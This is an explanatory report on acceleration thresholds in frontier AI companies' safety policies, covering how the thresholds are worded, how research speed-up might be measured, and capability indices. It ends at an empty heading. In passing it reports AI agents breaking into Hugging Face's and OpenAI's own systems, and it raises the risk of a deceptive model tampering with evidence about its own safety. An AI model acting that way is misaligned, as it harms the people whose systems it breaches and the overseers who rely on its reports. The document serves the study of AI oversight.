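# Measuring AI-driven research acceleration for use as a safety threshold

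## What the acceleration thresholds say

An acceleration threshold is a condition in an AI company's safety policy that concerns the pace of AI research itself. Most conditions in these policies concern what a model can do, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. An acceleration threshold applies when AI systems take over much of the work of making their own successors. If models then start to improve at two or five times the earlier pace, the company has committed to strengthen its safeguards or, in one case, to halt. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each contain such a condition. These policies are generally called safety frameworks. The companies wrote them voluntarily, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,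 an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

Until recently, the acceleration thresholds described a future possibility, but on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its own. The thresholds' exact wording now matters for judging that statement and for knowing what the company has to do next.

### How models improve, and why laboratories fear speed

To make a new model, a laboratory gathers a very large amount of text, code and other data and trains a neural network on it, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It then trains the model further on narrower goals, such as solving programming problems or following instructions. Before the main run, researchers do many smaller ones to test changes to the network, the data or the training procedure, and they keep the changes that help. A better model can therefore come from more compute,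 the amount of calculation that goes into training and experiments, or from better methods and data, which get more out of each unit of calculation. Both depend on staff, who think of the changes, write the code and decide which experiments to run on the chips.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a model gains from each unit of compute. Multiplying it by compute gives effective compute, a single measure of progress from both sources. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a model with three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, which makes a ninefold "effective scaleup". The model should perform roughly as well as one built with the old methods and nine times the compute. Anthropic has also used effective compute to schedule safety testing. From October 2024, it had to run comprehensive tests whenever effective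 compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made on top of the original training.

AI systems contribute to AI research mostly as extra labour. They write code, run experiments and analyse results, so methods improve faster than they otherwise would. The next model is better at the same work, so research can speed up again. Laboratories call the strong version of this loop recursive self-improvement. It is not yet known how strong the loop will be, because extra labour does not bring extra chips, and Anthropic cautions that doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress.

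Faster AI progress is a concern because safety work takes calendar time. Evaluators need weeks to build a test for a new ability, and engineers may need longer to harden a safeguard against people who try to get round it. If a year's worth of progress arrived in ten weeks, the safety work for it would have to fit into those ten weeks too. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gives this as the reason for its strictest level, warning that new abilities and risks could emerge too fast for current oversight to identify and contain them, and that humans might lose control of the AI system itself. Anthropic makes the related point that fast AI research could bring on every other danger in its policy, from biological weapons to sabotage by AI systems, in quick succession. It adds that by then AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and a model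 skilled at deception could have tampered with the evidence about its own safety.

A company that wants to act in time has to choose between leading and lagging indicators of acceleration. Leading indicators change before acceleration happens. One example is the share of week-long research assignments that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) completes without help, which can rise while new models are still arriving at the old pace. Lagging indicators change only afterwards. One example is the time between one main model and its successor, because nobody can tell that it has shrunk until the successor exists. Lagging indicators are firmer evidence, but the delay has already been a problem for at least one laboratory. In the first version of its prospectus, from 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until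 after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had happened before, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article that compares the successive filings.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025. Under it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement", meaning an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Each kind has a High and a Critical level. An ability is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm.

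A model reaches High in self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' baseline in 2024. This threshold concerns researcher speed-up, which is how much faster people do their research with AI than without it. A laboratory could meet it even if its models kept improving at the same pace as before. The only specific response OpenAI attaches to it is stronger security controls. For High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse and, where it uses the model internally on a large scale, against misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI says it set the self-improvement threshold this early because large investments in safety research, operations and security must be in place at Critical, and so need to be well advanced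 by the time research assistants of this quality appear.

Critical means that the model is capable of fully automated AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of a generational improvement in four weeks, which implies that one took about twenty weeks in 2024. Requiring several months at this pace prevents a single unusually fast improvement from triggering the threshold, but it also delays the warning. After three months, OpenAI would already have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate.

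This definition addresses attribution, or how much of a faster pace is due to AI, only by requiring that the model be "causing" the improvement. OpenAI offers no method for separating the model's contribution from that of new data centres or new hires.

The response to Critical is the most severe in any of these documents. OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, was among those to point out that OpenAI had not yet specified them in April 2025. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to halt after an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the case and makes a recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's summary of the revision, also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements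 if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

To become a tracked category, self-improvement had to meet five criteria. The risk must be plausible, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate in its harm or impossible to remedy. It must also be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of abilities that closely track the potential for harm. Abilities that don't meet the criteria go into a separate list of research categories, where OpenAI put two related abilities: acting over long periods without human direction, and surviving and copying oneself without permission. Until version 2, it had grouped all three as "model autonomy".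 By tracking only self-improvement out of the three, OpenAI committed itself to the view that this risk can be measured now, and its summary describes the tracked categories as areas where it has "mature evaluations". The leading indicator fits that description reasonably well, since a company can give an agent research tasks and score it, but the lagging indicator concerns a company's output over many months, which no evaluation of a single model will reveal.

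Version 2 may not last much longer. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework to reflect future models' abilities and the environments in which they operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI was still applying the existing levels two weeks later, when it placed its model Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. The self-improvement wording is therefore still in use, but it is best treated as provisional by anyone who borrows it.

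Astra is also the best available guide to what "halt" means in practice, because the framework has the same instruction for Critical cybersecurity as for Critical self-improvement. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was keeping its largest planned run on hold while smaller training continued. Its motives were mixed, because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts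 AI models and data. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation and described the stronger safeguards for release. The first Critical designation therefore led to a partial stoppage lasting weeks, during which OpenAI tightened its controls and continued the work that already met them. A halt over self-improvement might well look similar, with the added difficulty that the dangerous activity would be AI research itself.

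### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic's threshold has a broader title, "Automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now it evaluates only AI research, where it thinks AI systems are likely to be strong and where assessment is easier than in other fields. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, a system can meet the threshold in either of two ways.

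Under the replacement route, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, even if they have not replaced anyone. Anthropic takes "competitive" to mean within a factor of five, so a model that could do all of the work at four times the cost of the staff would count. Doing nearly all of the work would not be enough, even at a very low cost. Zinner reported that Anthropic judged full substitution did not seem close for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model in November 2026.

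The pace route concerns results, and it takes more unpacking. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, meaning the overall ability of its models and not their score on any one test. Double the rate means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline. (On the ninefold example above, that comes to something like an 81-fold effective scaleup and not an 18-fold one.)

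To meet the threshold, the pace of progress has to be double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also double the fastest extended rate that it has observed without them. Suppose that a score summarising many tests would normally rise by 10 points a year, and that its fastest sustained rise before AI began to help much was 14 points a year. The threshold would be 28 points a year, so a rise of 20 would not meet it despite being double the expected rate. The second condition is there because AI progress has always been uneven. A discovery such as a new training method can speed up progress for a while without any help from AI, and a company that compared only with the average could mistake the next such discovery for the start of self-improvement.

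"Extended" means that the historical rate used for comparison must cover at least three model generations, so a single exceptional release cannot raise the threshold. Anthropic sets no minimum duration for the doubled pace, whereas OpenAI requires it to last several months.

It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, presumably chosen deliberately because a firm causal estimate could take a long time. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic is trying to catch the start of a self-reinforcing process, so a one-time increase to a new steady pace would not meet the threshold.

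Because the threshold uses the word "expect", Anthropic can meet it before its models have shown any doubling, and it did so in November. Its filing of 10 November bases the determination on what the company expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it has observed from current models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document that accompanied the model's release, is dated 9 November and records that this model does not meet the threshold, with the caveat that the assessment is uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the system card assesses a single model and the filing assesses the direction of Anthropic's research. That seems right as a reading of the policy, but it means that a company can declare the threshold met on the basis of a forecast. The filing does not name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration.

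Five days before the filing, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and much other unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

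### What follows when Anthropic meets its threshold

Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. The policy has one column for what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's own plan starts with ambitious research into securing its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. The company also plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by insiders (human or AI), and training that departs from its published principles for its models. It plans to assess its models' behaviour systematically, drawing partly on interpretability, the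 study of a model's internal workings. It also wants its in-house testers to become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic reports its progress on these goals in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models won't make anyone, including teams backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about SL4, the second highest of five levels of model security described by the research institute RAND. The argument has to cover malicious employees with the widest access, up to the chief executive. The developer also has to show that the models themselves have no dangerous goals.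 The evidence for this has to meet very high standards, given that AI systems may have produced much of it.

Anthropic's commitments to delay are in an appendix on competitors, which calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If the race is close and some competitor is careless, the policy does not require a delay, though Anthropic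 writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Outside review is the firmest obligation. When a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess the report's conclusions, at least one external reviewer must see the full text, except for anything the company has to withhold for legal reasons. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must publish a written verdict, including any disagreements. It is unclear how this duty applies to the November determination, because Anthropic defines "highly capable" model by model, while the pace route concerns a trend, especially when the company meets it by expectation. The appendix on competitors extends to models that Anthropic will imminently develop, but the duty of review applies only to models that a report already covers, so a company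 could meet the threshold without yet owing the review. The question has been less pressing in Anthropic's case because METR had already reviewed the August report.

The table sets the conditions of the two companies side by side.

| Threshold | Condition | Compared with | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Effect equal to a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Researchers' baseline in 2024 | Security controls at the High standard |
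| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Human research scientists | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | A model generation in one fifth of the time, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The same halt |
| Anthropic, replacement route | Models could do the work of all research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five on cost | Anthropic's own staff | Company safety plan; outside review of heavily redacted reports; delay only in certain competitive situations |
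| Anthropic, pace route | Double the rate of progress, observed or expected, plausibly due in large part to automation | Both the expected rate and the fastest over at least three generations, without significant AI help | The same as for the replacement route |

Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the acceleration level for machine-learning research once people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. DeepMind doesn't quantify "substantially" or specify a historical period, so its condition for the pace of progress is less precise than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

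### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold several times in under two years, and the revisions explain some of the odder clauses. It first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy, to cover systems that could significantly advance AI development. The same version dropped predefined tests because they might miss new risks or prove too cautious. Instead, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case that its models were far enough from the threshold. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level by fully automating entry-level AI research work, and the upper level by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling means growth in effective compute.

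The lower level was the first to become hard to assess. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". By then the company had stopped relying on those judgements alone, having promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the level.

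Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed two weeks later. According to GovAI, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of ability. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with the division between company plans and industry recommendations. Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new test for acceleration was whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

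Readers soon noticed that this could mean either the pace at which AI systems as a whole improve or the productivity of researchers. A company might double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled its pace. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic chose the pace of improvement. By version 3.4, it had also replaced the fixed years with the expected rate and the fastest extended rate. The newer comparison is harder to pass by accident, but it is also harder for outsiders to check, because anyone can look up what happened between 2018 and 2024, while only Anthropic knows how much progress it would have expected to make without AI.

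The July revision also settled a question from internal discussion about whether the threshold should cover a case where growth in compute slows and AI assistance makes up the whole loss. Progress would then continue at its usual pace, though without AI it would have been dramatically slower. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because in such a case there may be good reason to think that progress will carry on at its usual pace and not speed up. AI could therefore come to account for most of a laboratory's progress without the pace route ever applying, if other sources of progress disappeared at the same time. Anthropic admitted in its note on the change that the threshold, which is meant to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize". It has not revised the wording since. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), updated on 2 December,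 three weeks after the determination, still lists version 3.4 as the latest.

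## Choosing what is to be timed

In August 2026, Anthropic described its own research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Without a definition, "twice as fast" could refer to any of four quantities:

- the interval between model generations, where a generation is the step from one main model to its successor
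- the gain in models' overall capability per year
- the growth of effective compute per year
- the output per researcher, such as the amount of code written or the number of experiments run

These quantities don't always move together. Engineers can write several times as much code while the models improve at the old pace, and releases can come more often while each brings a smaller improvement. OpenAI built its lagging indicator on the interval between generations. Anthropic chose the gain in overall capability and used effective compute to explain what doubling means. The gain in capability is the closest of the four to the underlying worry that models will become dangerous faster than safety work can follow. But it is hard to measure, so the other three remain attractive substitutes.

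### The interval from o1 to o3

The measured interval between generations depends heavily on which dates one picks. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3. It released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December but released it only on 16 April 2025, the day after it published the framework.

| Counted from | Counted to | Interval | One fifth |
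|---|---|---|---|
| Full o1 | Announcement of o3 | 15 days | 3 days |
| o1-preview | Announcement of o3 | 99 days | 20 days |
| Full o1 | Release of o3 | 132 days | 26 days |
| o1-preview | Release of o3 | 216 days | 43 days |

The longest interval is about fourteen times the shortest. A laboratory that produced an equivalent improvement every 30 days would meet the threshold if it used the interval from o1-preview to the release of o3, but not if it used any of the other three.

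OpenAI's implied baseline is about 20 weeks, or 140 days. The closest match is the 132 days between the two full releases, though OpenAI does not state in the framework which dates it used. It may have measured something else, such as the time its researchers spent on o3, which outsiders cannot see. If it counted the days between releases, about four fifths of them fell in 2025, even though the threshold compares with progress in 2024.

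OpenAI could settle the dates in a sentence, but defining "equivalent progress" would be harder. A May 2026 critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI has given no working definition of a generational improvement, no way to compare the size of one release with another, and no specific duration for "several months". The first two objections seem right to me, because a company could call every monthly update a generation or reserve the word for one model a year.

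Deciding whether two steps are equally large requires a measure of capability, so the interval cannot replace one. The critique proposes dropping the interval and halting once the models' time horizon passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task that the models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### What release dates leave out

Even with clear dates and steps of equal size, the interval between releases can shrink without any piece of work going faster, because laboratories work on several generations at once. Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to bring a model from first experiments to release, and starts a new one every six months. It will then release a model every six months. If it hires more staff and buys more chips, it can start and release one every four months, although each model still takes a year.

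A change of method can also shorten the interval. OpenAI wrote in the same framework that it could develop and release better models more often than ever, because advances in reasoning (training models to work through a problem at length before answering) brought new abilities with less training. Both o1 and o3 came from that change, so the interval between them may be a poor baseline for generations that need a large new training run.

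Timing only public releases would miss models that a laboratory uses internally. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", though without a jump as large as the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic had no plans to release the model, but staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. It may therefore be helping to build its successors. Counting every model a laboratory trains would be no better. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. A usable rule would have to count a model from the day staff begin to rely on it,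 and only if it is better than the last one by a stated amount.

Safety pauses distort calendar-time measurements in the other direction. The compute figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show that the company's two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face breach was only a partial interruption, although it looks like a gap in progress on the calendar.

On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams reorganised their work, and the two-week pause occurred during this period. Most of the compute used for experiments with Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures.

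The restrictions of 7 August applied specifically to Astra and had a different effect. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models' share of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total shrank by only about 2 per cent. Researchers had moved to other models. Someone timing Astra would have recorded a delay, although the laboratory's experiments continued at almost the same scale.

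The difference between a calendar delay and a delay in progress may be even larger in Anthropic's case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Amodei says no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

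The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts the effect on capabilities at a small fraction of that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is presumably this small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the postponed run can start with better methods. The estimate depends on a model of how AI research will unfold, and its exact size deserves little confidence, but the direction is plausible.

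Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, an experiment in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. If that rule stayed in force throughout the period of rapid automation, he expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. But the wait might not change that model's release date. A pause that hardly matters can therefore lengthen a calendar interval, while a more important one leaves it unchanged. Subtracting declared pauses from the interval would not fix this, because research continues during them.

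### The gain in capability per year

Measuring how much better models become each year avoids several of these problems. The result does not depend on how many models a laboratory works on at once, what it calls them, or whether it reaches a given level in one large step or four small ones. Unreleased models can count too, if the evaluators have access to them. Safety teams also care about this quantity directly, because their deadlines depend on when models acquire dangerous abilities.

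Capability has no natural unit, so "double the rate" can mean different things on different scales. Suppose the longest task models can manage grows from one hour to two, then to four, then to eight, over three years. The yearly gains are one, two and four hours, so the pace doubles every year when progress is measured in hours. But the task length doubles exactly once each year, so the pace is constant when progress is measured in doublings. A threshold set at double the pace, with no scale specified, could be met repeatedly or not at all on the same data.

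Tests can also stop registering gains in capability. Anthropic conceded in its August report that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in its models' capabilities, as Axios reported. Progress measured by such a test would appear to stop even though it might be speeding up.

### Effective compute and the step from 9 to 81

Measuring progress in effective compute gives "doubling the pace" a definite meaning. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. If that is one year's progress, two years at the same pace would bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9), because growth compounds. Doubling the pace therefore means growing 81-fold in one year. An 18-fold increase in a year would be only about 1.3 times the baseline pace.

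If chips keep arriving at the usual rate, compute still grows threefold, and efficiency has to supply the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the laboratory has to make three years' worth of efficiency gains in one year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, efficiency has to improve at triple its former pace for overall progress to double.

The result depends on how much of the baseline growth came from compute. If that share is *s* on the logarithmic scale, and compute keeps growing as before, then efficiency must improve (*k* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*) times as fast as before for overall progress to speed up by a factor of *k*. Doubling the pace of overall progress therefore requires efficiency to improve three times as fast if compute supplied half of the growth, and four times as fast if it supplied two thirds. OpenAI does not express its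 threshold in effective compute, but on this scale and with an even split, its fivefold pace would require efficiency to improve nine times as fast. These thresholds are therefore harder to reach than they sound, at least if AI speeds up progress only by improving methods.

Effective compute gives doubling a clear meaning, and it can also be split into its two parts, which helps identify the source of an acceleration. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR suggested that tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research could give earlier signs of progress than the evidence Anthropic had presented.

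Nobody can observe effective compute directly. To find that a new model represents an 81-fold increase, evaluators have to estimate how well the old methods would have done with 81 times the compute, and no laboratory will use that much compute on outdated methods to check. The estimate is harder for outsiders because laboratories rarely publish how much compute they use. Measuring progress in effective compute also still requires measuring capability, because someone has to judge when an old-style model and a new one perform equally well.

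### Why doubled productivity does not count

Output per researcher is the easiest of the four quantities for a laboratory to collect, and it changes soonest when staff begin to use AI. It is suitable evidence for OpenAI's High level, which concerns how much help researchers get, but poor evidence of acceleration.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reports that the number of lines of code each engineer merged into the company's codebase per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025 and more steeply in 2026. While that number was constant, Anthropic went from having no models to selling some of the best in the world. Since output per engineer did not rise during such rapid progress, its later rise does not show that progress has sped up.

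One reason for the gap is that AI speeds up some parts of research more than others. Suppose a project needs five weeks of coding and five weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks instead of ten, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. In discussing its own records, OpenAI says it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

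Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that doubled productivity does not count, which therefore makes a large difference to when its threshold is met. In the 9-to-81 example, if AI doubled every researcher's productivity and, generously, this doubled the pace of efficiency gains, efficiency would grow ninefold in a year instead of threefold. Compute would still grow threefold, so effective compute would grow 27 times, which is a year and a half of progress at the baseline pace. The pace would have risen by half, well short of double. In practice the rise would probably be smaller, because the more productive researchers would be competing for the same chips.

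### A definition put to forecasters

The most careful public attempt to define an acceleration precisely comes from a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction. They asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions or on similar platforms, how likely a "3X acceleration" was. METR published the definition and the results in August 2025 in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

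The event would occur if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. A year's progress at the old rate would then take four months. With the round numbers from Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 729-fold in a year instead of ninefold.

METR also defined the growth in effective compute between two models. It is the factor by which a team using the methods available at the time of the earlier model would have had to increase compute to match the later one. The team would have about three months to adapt those methods to the larger scale. Earlier research had often compared models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. METR rejected perplexity because it misses improvements from later stages of training, such as those behind reasoning models.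 Instead, it asked forecasters to imagine a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. This covers more of what matters, but it makes the definition depend on the judgement of an imaginary panel.

The specialists gave the acceleration a median probability of 20 per cent, and the superforecasters 8 per cent. These rose to 20.5 and 18 per cent when the forecasters assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. Both groups thought a significant acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to speed up. If they are right, nearly all of the acceleration would have to come from better methods. If compute and efficiency contributed equally to the baseline pace, tripling the overall pace without faster growth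 in compute would require efficiency to improve five times as fast as before.

Despite the detailed definition, METR saw signs in the written explanations that some participants had understood the concepts differently. The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. In its summary, METR also describes the event as three years of recent progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. That baseline runs from about 2022 to 2025 rather than 2018 to 2024, and the two baselines would give different thresholds if progress was faster in one period than in the other.

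Participants who agreed on a number still disagreed about the danger. For each of four extreme events, such as the world's energy consumption halving or doubling in one year, the specialists' median probability was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. METR treats the results as no more than suggestive, because there were only eighteen participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, the results give anyone drafting a threshold a reason to test first whether several readers reach the same verdict when they apply the wording to the same past data.

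## Testing whether progress has sped up

To apply a pace threshold to past data, researchers usually plot each model's score against its release date and look for a point where scores begin to rise faster. The scores have to measure the same ability over several years. Even then, a few recent models can produce a steeper line by chance.

### How a capability index is built

The scores have to come from more than one test, because nearly every 2023 model would have failed a test hard enough to distinguish between 2026 models, and current models get almost full marks on the tests that suited older ones. A capability index links many tests into one scale. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second test is. A model that took only the easy test can then go on the same scale as one that took only the hard test.

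The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, traces the method to a paper by Ho and colleagues, "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (a benchmark is a standard test for AI models). It uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has one number, its ability *θ*. Each test has two: its difficulty *b*, and its discrimination *a*, which describes how sharply scores on the test rise with ability. The predicted score is

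score = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the discrimination is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the test's difficulty should score 73 per cent, and a model two units above it should score 88 per cent.

A computer starts with guesses for all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations, compares the predicted scores with the real ones, and adjusts all the guesses together to make the errors as small as it can. Not every model needs to have taken every test. The fit does not determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes two models by hand, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Have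 AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). On another version of the scale, Epoch AI estimated that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year on average, which would be many points on the current scale. The choice of scale doesn't affect a comparison of two periods, because it multiplies both slopes by the same factor.

Stretching the scale unevenly could change whether progress appears to have sped up. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that index scores put models in roughly the right order but that the distances between them depend on modelling assumptions. It compares them to IQ scores, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The formula does give a point on the index a definite meaning, since on any one test each extra point multiplies the odds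 of success by the same factor. But equal steps in the odds need not be equally important for research, or equally dangerous. The essay also warns that test designers choose tasks with current models in mind, so two measures that bend at the same date may share a flaw instead of confirming each other. These are good reasons to look for a break on several measures built from different kinds of task, and to be wary of a small break.

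Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI. According to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public data, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

The scores have wide margins of error. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, that model scores 162.1, with a 95 per cent interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and Claude Mythos 5 scores 161.3, with an interval from 157.3 to 165.4. Anthropic calculates these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks, and recording how far the scores move. This method probably understates the uncertainty. A simple average varies only half as much across random 80 per cent portions of one set of tests as it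 would across entirely new sets as large as the original.

### The slope-ratio test

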